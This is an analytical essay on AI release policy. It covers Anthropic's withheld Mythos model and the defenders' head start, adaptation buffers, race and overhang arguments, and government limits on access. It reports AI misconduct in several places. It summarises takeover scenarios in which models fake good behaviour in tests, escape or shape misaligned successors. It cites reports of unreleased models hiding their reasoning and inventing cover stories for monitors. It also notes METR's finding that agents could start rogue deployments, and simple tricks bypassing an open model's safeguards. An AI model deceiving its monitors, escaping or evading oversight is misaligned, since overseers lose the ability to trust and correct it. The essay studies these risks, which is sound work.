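VulnCheck has a commercial interest too. It sells data about software flaws and ended its November post by promoting its products, as KIberblick points out. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning project and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it found in 15 projects. It credits this to checking every finding before it sends a report, which also keeps the number of reports low. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but each party chose numbers that suited it.

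VulnCheck also argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. But the number could be low either because the flaws were useless to attackers or because defenders fixed them in time, so it doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

### Did firms change how they patch?

By October there were signs of change well beyond the partners. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), security consultants described clients who had mobilised as soon as they heard about Mythos. Company boards had started listening to their security staff. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture recalled that about 80% of the early conversations were about patching faster, and estimated that by October about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach.

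That usually meant working out which flaws an attacker could reach. A moderate flaw on a machine exposed to the internet may be more urgent than a serious one behind a well-configured firewall. Firms also had to stop ignoring minor flaws, because AI models are good at combining several of them into one attack.

This is weaker evidence than a count of patches, because the consultants sell the services they were describing. They also said that progress varied greatly between firms and that old obstacles still slowed repairs. But most of these firms had no access to Mythos, so this is some of the best evidence that people can act on a warning about a model they have never used.

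### How long did the head start last?

The time Glasswing gave defenders is an example of an adaptation buffer, the delay before a new frontier capability becomes widely available. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, used the term in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that governments can't keep a dangerous capability rare for long, because it keeps getting cheaper, and that they should use the time before it spreads to strengthen society's defences.

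Pilz, Heim and Brown had already explained why there is usually such a period, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips and training methods reduce the cost of building a model with a given level of ability. More developers can then afford that level, but the richest ones can use the same savings to reach a higher one. The richest therefore tend to get each new capability first, and the rest follow once the cost has fallen far enough. In a simple version of this:

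buffer in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year)

If the cost falls to a third each year, a developer with a third of the leader's budget catches up in one year, and one with half the budget catches up in about seven and a half months. Followers may catch up faster if they can copy published methods or train on a leading model's answers.

For attackers, the important date is usually when a comparable open-weight model appears. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so its developer can't watch for misuse or take it back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute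 described this gap, also called the adaptation buffer, as time for defenders to prepare.

In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models' lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag in AI ability generally is shorter, at about four months in May 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Software defenders may therefore get more time than people preparing for other uses of AI.

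There are three ways to estimate how long the head start on Mythos lasted:

| What ended the head start | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5 | June | About two months |
| Z.ai released GLM-5.3 | August | About four to five months |
| Open-weight models matched Mythos after Epoch's usual lag | October or early November | Six to seven months |

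Two months is too short. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, and the Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic soon disabled customers' access after the US government applied export controls.

The August date is probably the best guide. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an American government testing centre had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

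Epoch's lag of six to seven months can be reconciled with the earlier date. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it would mean the model matched the frontier of about January or February, so it was probably somewhat weaker than Mythos overall. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into something valuable. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission in April, so defenders had no head start on them.

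#### Enough time for one flaw, too little for thousands

Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. Users customarily get another 45 days to update, so the whole process takes about two months. If attackers got a comparable model in mid-August, a maintainer who received a report by mid-June could normally have protected most users in time.

A head start of four to five months was therefore long enough for a single flaw to go through the whole process. Most flaws did not, because they had to wait for someone to confirm them and then fix them. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. By early September, after GLM-5.3 came out, maintainers had patched 421 reported flaws out of 26,153 candidates. The formula for usable time covers one action at a time, so it needs a further condition when the same few people have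 to handle thousands of flaws.

The last step was also getting more dangerous. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the update to users, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 simple tools and the information that was public before each update. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), these were all the releases current between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

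Attackers were doing similar things outside the laboratory. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the venture capital firm a16z, relays an account from the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August someone used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program through flaws that had been public for four days. The agents first broke in within four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

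So many critical flaws became known in October that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into fixing flaws. That may be right, but these people joined after the head start had ended.

### Would an earlier public release have helped?

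Defenders used the head start to make hundreds of documented repairs, some in software that much of the world relies on, and probably many more inside the partner companies. It also gave other firms a reason to reconsider how they patch. It was much less useful to open-source projects, which often had nobody free to make the repairs.

Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have made that shortage worse. Many more people would have used it to scan the same popular projects and sent their findings to the same maintainers, usually without paying a security firm to check them first. Attackers would have gotten the model on the same day, so defenders would have had no head start.

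Withholding Mythos kept it from many companies outside the partnership whose programmers could have repaired their own code. At first, confidentiality agreements also stopped partners from sharing what they learned with those companies. Anthropic later relaxed these agreements, admitted about 150 more organisations in June, and in August let business customers scan their code with a successor model. These customers saw the results but could not use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Anthropic could have offered such scans sooner without a public release. In the meantime, firms could do a good deal with the models already on sale, as the 2,100 fixes made with Opus 4.7 show.

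Those fixes also suggest a better argument for early release, which is that the weaker models before Mythos gave defenders a chance to practise. Mozilla began using AI to look for flaws in Firefox in February, and had worked with Opus 4.6 before it received hundreds of findings from Mythos. It presumably learned how to check and sort such reports while there were still few of them. This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, and Glasswing offers no better example. But Mozilla could also assign more than 100 developers to the job. The maintainer of radare2 had practised too, fixing every flaw that an OpenAI tool found early in the year, and still faced another 372.

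At the rate maintainers were working, another month's notice would have produced about 100 more open-source patches, and more if they had used the time to recruit help. Several cheaper measures address the shortage directly. Anthropic formed a partnership in May to help maintainers sort their reports, and its scanning service for open-source projects, which opened in October, sends a proposed fix with each report, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). In August, the month GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The Next Web describes the money as credits, which pay for AI use but not for maintainers' time.

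Anthropic could have set up all of this before it announced Mythos. An earlier public release would have eased the shortage of maintainers only if it had led someone to pay for more of them. After more than three years of public releases, many projects still had too few.

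## Does early release bring the danger closer?

A released AI model can warn society of what is coming, but it also earns money, spurs rivals to compete, and gives other developers a research tool and a source of text to train on. Each of these effects could bring the next, more dangerous system closer, so people who start preparing earlier may also have to finish earlier. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

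### What rivals did

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety and other departments to develop AI prototypes and products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Trust and safety teams normally look for ways a product could harm people, so the move may have weakened Google's checks while it was speeding up development. *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, describes a "code red" and plans to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

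In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini 3 was gaining ground. Fortune (2025) reports that he promised a new reasoning model the following week in a memo. Nobody trains such a model in a week, so OpenAI must already have had it. A rival's release can change when a company launches a model without speeding up the model's development.

Google would probably have launched a chatbot before long even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Its researchers had pioneered some of the technology, and Fortune (2023) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company was testing its AI internally and hoped to share more soon. OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by rivals, according to a press report summarised by Willison in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. If OpenAI had waited, another company might have started the same race some months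 later.

The race also seems to have changed Google's products more than the size of its models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year from GPT-3 in 2020, a leading model in December 2023 would have been trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used about 5 × 10^25. This doesn't rule out an acceleration, because the estimate of growth after February 2022 ranges from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

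### Money and chips

The concern that early release attracts investment is harder to dismiss. Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI in January 2023, although the two companies had been negotiating since before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

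Suppose sales would have grown only 2.5-fold in 2023 without those releases. They then ended the year 6 ÷ 2.5, or 2.4, times as high as they would have been. At 2.5-fold growth, that puts them ahead by:

log 2.4 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 0.96 years, or about 11 months

This doesn't mean that dangerous AI came 11 months closer. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the surge and would have sold well anyway, and many of the chips run models for customers instead of training new ones. But AI products may also have contributed to the later growth of 2.5-fold a year, in which case the calculation leaves out part of their effect.

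Any effect of early release on AI's abilities would take time to appear, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This acceleration came nearly two years after ChatGPT and depended on a new training method. ChatGPT's success may have helped pay for the research, but the timing can't show that.

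Revenue matters more as models become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, or about 150-fold over four years. A rich company could pay for the first few increases from its research budget, but could hardly continue without customers, or investors who expect customers. In late 2025 OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year and was counting on raising another $100 billion. Computing power is such companies' largest expense, at more than half of their spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

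Growth in training might have slowed without releases, so its steadiness doesn't show that they had no effect. Revenue is probably the main way release speeds up AI. Because that revenue depends on the whole series of releases, it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed.

### Released models as tools and teachers

AI models now help build their successors. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams no longer hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because AI agents do much of that work. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

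OpenAI's researchers would have the company's agents whether or not it released them. A release gives other developers similar help, which should matter most to those whose own models are much weaker. There seems to be no good measurement of how much this speeds them up.

Developers can also collect a released model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. The evidence that this speeds up rivals is indirect. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 closing in on American ones released only months before, as one would expect if rivals were copying. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* credits DeepSeek with several technical innovations. It also estimates that better methods and data make a model of a given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. Followers would therefore catch up fairly quickly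 even without copying.

Copying mostly helps developers who are behind, so it speeds up the spread of a dangerous capability more than its first appearance. This shortens the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between the two. A shorter buffer matters a great deal for cybercrime, but less if the danger is that a company loses control of the most capable model in the world.

### Alexander's objection

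Scott Alexander criticized the short gaps between OpenAI's releases, and argued on Astral Codex Ten that a company that wanted gradual change would also slow its research. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to do whatever environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a threat.

Alexander wrote that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", because the research behind them brings dangerous AI closer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. If they were right, people working on how to control it had lost 12 of their 20 years, but Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

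He also set out how OpenAI might reply. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can slow down for two years at some point without losing the lead, and safety researchers will learn more from that time if it comes when dangerous systems are close. So the careful developers should go at full speed now and slow down later.

Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. The plan also requires companies to give up profitable products later, when their lead is most valuable. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), some AI companies wanted someone else to slow things down. This suggests that it had not become any easier for a company to slow down alone.

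He objects mainly to fast research, and a company could in principle release early while researching slowly. But releases fund research and push rivals to do more of it, so early release is hard to separate from fast research.

### Institutions that need years

Releases may also come too close together to help institutions prepare. A degree takes three years or more, politicians go several years between elections, and a large public project can take a decade. If society needs five years to adapt to ChatGPT, releasing a better model four months later does little to help it adapt sooner. California's law took 37 months, and few of the dozens of models companies released in that time can have sped it up.

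A reasonable objection is that frequent releases needn't overwhelm institutions, because they don't start again with each model. A firm that adopts AI late will go straight to the newest version, much as some countries adopted mobile phones without building many landlines. A law on frontier models also covers future models.

But if a firm can skip four models and adopt the fifth, it didn't need the first four to prepare. Intermediate models mainly help people who practise on them, as Mozilla's developers did before they received hundreds of findings from Mythos. For everyone else, a later release leads to earlier preparation only if it reveals something earlier ones didn't.

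### Would waiting cause a bigger jump later?

In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI answered the charge that it was hurrying by arguing that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the later stages slower, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is unused potential that developers could suddenly put to use. If AI development stops while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, whoever resumes it can immediately train a far larger model, and society has to deal with several years of progress in a few months.

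Unused capability can also build up when people don't know what existing models can do. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a discussion under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had such a large impact because people had badly underestimated language models. A later release might have surprised people more. This is a good argument for telling people what models can do, though not necessarily for releasing them.

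The argument about chips is weaker. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. Otherwise, progress resumes at its old rate. Catching up completely is unlikely, because developers learn from each training run and also lose revenue, investment and recruits during a pause.

A company can also withhold a model from the public without stopping research. If it keeps training new models, it is using its chips, so unused computing power doesn't build up. The compute argument therefore applies mostly to pauses in training and has little bearing on whether to release a finished model.

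Even for a pause in training, some people exaggerate the likely jump. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips each quadrupled performance, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power (4^3). Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money would buy about 3.3 times as much after three years (1.49^3). A 3.3-fold jump would still matter, but it's less than one year's normal growth in the computing power used to train leading models.

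The idea has little historical support either. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly improved between 1939 and 1963, first because of the Second World War and then because private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines. Once they could, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to the old trend.

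#### Do chips keep improving regardless?

A long pause in AI would probably slow chip development, because AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPU chips. Jet engines kept improving without demand from racing cars because air forces and airlines wanted them, but AI developers are much more important to chipmakers than racing teams were to engine makers. The surge in chip sales after ChatGPT also suggests that chip supply responds to demand for AI products.

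Altman himself has tried to increase the supply of chips. Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024) relays a report that he wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a project to build chip factories. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, pointed out that this would add to the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. Lovely thought Altman was unlikely to raise the money. Still, it's hard to treat the chip supply as outside Altman's influence when he has asked investors to help increase it.

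The race between AI developers hasn't used up the spare chips, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company that made a breakthrough could still expand quickly if it could rent the rest.

One part of OpenAI's argument holds up under these tests, the claim that time is more valuable when very dangerous models are near. AI Impacts agrees, because researchers can then study stronger systems and people have a clearer idea of what they face. Losing a year now to gain a few months at that stage could be worthwhile, if such a trade were possible.

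### Working out the net effect

A release adds w − s months of preparation time, where w is how many months sooner people start preparing and s is how many months sooner the dangerous system arrives. This treats every month as equally useful, which is unlikely. Let a be the amount of preparation people get done in each month gained at the start, and b the amount they would have done in each month lost at the end. The change in preparation is then:

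(a × w) − (b × s)

With w at 12 months and s at 8, the result depends heavily on a and b, as these invented cases show.

| Assumption | a | b | Change in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months are equally useful | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| The last months are twice as useful, because the danger is clearer | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| People spend half of the early months arguing about whether the danger is real | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
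| The early months allow slow projects that nobody could finish later | 2 | 1 | +16 |

Someone who believes in overhangs would object that the lost months are early ones. Suppose the release removes 11 early months and adds three late ones, so the system arrives eight months sooner. If late months are twice as useful, the change is 12 − 11 + (3 × 2), a gain of seven. Early release could therefore produce a gain instead of a loss, but only if it lengthens the final stage.

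#### Real numbers for ChatGPT

In the comments on Christiano's post, Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate s for ChatGPT. Habryka thought its release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so this was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that percentage, but thought most of the effect would have come later anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

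Christiano guessed that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building AGI and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have alerted people just as well, w was about 15 weeks. Christiano's guess then implies that ChatGPT added 11 to 14 weeks of preparation time, while Habryka's implies a result between losing one week and gaining seven. On these figures, ChatGPT probably added some time, but a few months at most.

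Both w and s could be far larger if people would otherwise have noticed AI much later. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* describes a world in which the public first learns about language models in 2025. People there start preparing more than two years later than they really did, but AI also develops more slowly because nobody is racing to build AGI. Reasons to think ChatGPT was an important warning also tend to be reasons to think it was an important cause of the race.

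Earlier notice also doesn't always lead to earlier action. Legislatures often consider bills on an annual timetable, so 15 weeks' less notice might have delayed California's first bill by a year or not at all.

Very little of this calculation is based on measurement. Epoch AI has used data to estimate the growth in chip sales, training and chip performance, but has not estimated how much of that growth early release caused. The values of s for ChatGPT are two people's guesses from early 2023, and the value of w comes from one remark about GPT-4. Nobody appears to have measured how much more useful a late month is than an early one.

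Even with these rough numbers, the case for later releases is weaker. For most of them, w is probably close to zero, but each still brings in revenue and gives rivals a system to beat. If a release brings a dangerous system even two weeks closer, society has that much less time to prepare.

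## Does holding back a model help if its developer keeps using it?

Even if releasing a model can bring dangerous systems closer, withholding it from customers may not delay them much, because the company usually goes on using the model, often to help build the next one. Withholding also widens the internal-public gap between the company's own models and those the public can use, so outsiders get less notice of the next system.

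Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI may develop. Anthropic disclosed the model six weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, for general use on 9 June. Anthropic therefore had access to a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public did.

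The cost of such a delay depends on what happens to the next system:

change in notice = (how much later the dangerous system arrives) − (how much later the public sees the current model)

Suppose a company has just finished a model and would need another 12 months to build a dangerous successor. These invented cases show what different policies would do.

| What the company does | Public sees the model | Successor arrives | Notice |
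|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | Now | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Withholds it for six months and keeps developing at full speed | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Withholds it for six months, and lost revenue slows development a little | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |
| Withholds it for six months and stops development for as long | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

Withholding a model gives the public less notice of its successor, unless it delays the successor by at least as long as the model is withheld. Withholding can still be worthwhile for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos to protect people from Mythos itself. A company can also restore some of the lost notice by describing the model without releasing it.

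### The argument against delaying release

The AI Futures Project worries most about AI systems seizing power, either for goals of their own or on behalf of a few people. Its post reduces the path to such a takeover to a cycle:

1. A company puts a model to work inside, where it helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work inside and the cycle starts again.

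The AI Futures Project thinks that testing each model before release and holding back any that fail comes too late, even though the catastrophe happens at the second step. By then, the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals, and a successor able to take over would be very hard to keep inside the company. It might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Rivalry between companies or countries would create pressure to release something so useful. The model might also escape, or someone might steal it.

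The group's best-known work, the scenario AI 2027, has the same structure. In late 2027 a model fully automates AI research and builds a successor that doesn't share human goals. By December the leaders of the company and the government are deferring to the successor. Its descendants kill humanity in 2030, years after the chance to stop them has passed.

On this view, the decisive moment is when a company lets a model take over its research, and outsiders can intervene only if they know roughly what AI the company has. They can learn this from a public release, which also gives more people access to strong AI and lets them use it for safety research and for working out what to believe and how to cooperate. The group guesses that giving selected partners access, as in Project Glasswing, brings society few of these benefits, because only a full release shows what a model can do and makes the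 wider public aware of it.

It concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. It would have companies release models close to automating AI research *before* using them for that research. The group holds these views tentatively. It does not favour faster AI development, and in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

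The first half of the argument, that internal use can be the dangerous part, is well supported. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar case in January 2025. Testing before sale suits a product that mainly endangers its buyer, such as a car. A powerful AI model can harm the public while still inside the company, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody intended. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example, since the OpenAI models responsible were unreleased.

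The second half is weaker. If Anthropic had released Mythos in February, users would have learned that it was extremely good at finding software flaws, but much less about what Anthropic's own copies were doing. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and wider powers, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and never offer to customers.

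Amodei says Mythos persuaded policymakers while the public still couldn't use it, which also fits poorly with the claim that partner access achieves little. He has an interest in saying so, but the AI Futures Project's opposing view is only a guess.

### Reasons to hold back anyway

The most obvious reason to withhold a model is that criminals might use it. The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It is unsure about the next one to five years, because release also lets more defenders use the model and shows everyone the risks. Over the longer term, it thinks delay is probably harmful, since the worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents. In that case, how well society has handled AI overall would matter more than any particular defence.

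The group judged that Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training. Global catastrophe is a very high bar for withholding a model. Criminals with such a model could do a great deal of damage to hospitals and schools without reaching that bar, and defenders would have lost their head start if it had been released that early.

A company could also try to keep the gap open permanently, so that defenders always had better models than attackers. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse. But it would be expensive and require discipline, and if the company ever released its best model, society would face the sudden jump in capabilities that iterative deployment is supposed to prevent.

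The group thinks faster research by rivals is plausibly the biggest downside of release. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. This might reduce the problem, but a rival could still train its own models on their answers to ordinary questions.

Anthropic also delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race", Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. The delay lost Anthropic business, and the public learned nothing from the model it had kept back. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which suggests that a single company's restraint may gain very little time if a rival is about to release something similar.

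Delaying release might still be a first step towards delaying development. The AI Futures Project considers this very possible and asks people who have this plan to admit it, at least to themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic took both steps at once. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Amodei announced that Anthropic had also put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment.

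The two decisions probably had a common cause, so they don't show that one leads to the other. The delay to development may also be tiny. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group suspects its model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, if the pause in releases lasts more than about a week, the public will probably lose more warning time than the training delay adds.

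### What the US government restricted

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted access to new AI models. Anthropic received the first order on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off every customer.

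The government's letter did not say what the danger was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen this method reveal only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if every such method justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. The government later allowed access for certain trusted partners and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

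The second case concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners got access at first, and that Altman told staff officials were approving them "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed but said this process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. It promised a public release within weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

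Neither restriction was aimed at the companies' own use of their models. The export controls may have slowed Anthropic's internal work because they covered its foreign employees. But American staff could keep using the models, and a researcher's nationality has little to do with whether it is safe to let an AI build its successor. The request to OpenAI concerned only the launch. Both restrictions were short, so they can't have reduced the public's warning time by much, but a longer one of the same kind would widen the gap between the models developers use and those the public can use.

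### How wide is the gap?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

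Some insiders wanted to stop training new models. Others suggested keeping the strongest models in-house permanently and selling products built with them. The public would get a new medicine or mathematical proof without using the model behind it, and people would learn less from each release about what AI could do.

These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But mathematical results obtained with unreleased models are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. An Anthropic spokesperson also accepted the central point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

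### The answer depends on the hazard

Withholding a model helps against cyberattacks for a few months if defenders can use it in the meantime, as Glasswing's partners did. Once attackers can download something similar, the benefit shrinks and withholding the model mainly handicaps defenders. Releasing it with safeguards is an awkward compromise because attack and defence begin with the same work. By Anthropic's account, the trick that apparently alarmed the government in June was asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

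The case for safeguards is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. The AI Futures Project thinks attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology than in computer security, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less disruption to defenders' work. Anthropic used this approach in June, when it offered one model in two forms. Fable 5 blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners. The public could still see most of what the model could do. If a developer can't make the safeguards work, it has a good reason to withhold the model for a long time, since new vaccines and better ventilation take much longer than a software patch.

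Withholding a model does much less to prevent loss of control. It helps a little because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release. But a misaligned model can still sabotage research, escape or shape its successor. To reduce this danger, a company has to change how it uses the model internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic did some of this with Mythos by introducing a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. A day is a short time to find out whether a new kind of model can be trusted with access to a company's computers.

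Withholding a model makes the concentration of power worse. The company keeps the advantage to itself or shares it with partners that it or the government chooses. Approving OpenAI's customers one by one may have been a sensible security measure, but it also let officials decide which firms got a powerful tool first. Public release spreads the advantage more widely, although the developer will still have its next model before anyone else.

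### Telling people without releasing the model

A company that has good reason to withhold a model can still warn people about it. For a release to lead to preparation, people must notice the model, take it as a sign of what is coming, act, and finish preparing in time. Different ways of warning people help with different steps.

| Method | Links it serves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Noticing and seeing what is coming, for specialists | The company chooses what to publish |
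| Demonstrations | Noticing and seeing what is coming, for the public | They seldom suggest what to do |
| Government testing | Seeing what is coming and acting, for officials | It often begins only when a release is near |
| Reports on internal use | Seeing what is coming, for regulators | They are often confidential and hard to check |
| Access for partners | Acting and finishing in time | Everyone else has to wait |

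Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview even though it was withholding the model. In the report, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It removed passages that might help people misuse the model or reveal trade secrets, so readers had to trust the company about what was missing. There may also be less to publish about a model that no customer will use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether companies test internal models as thoroughly as the ones they release.

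Independent testers can check some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

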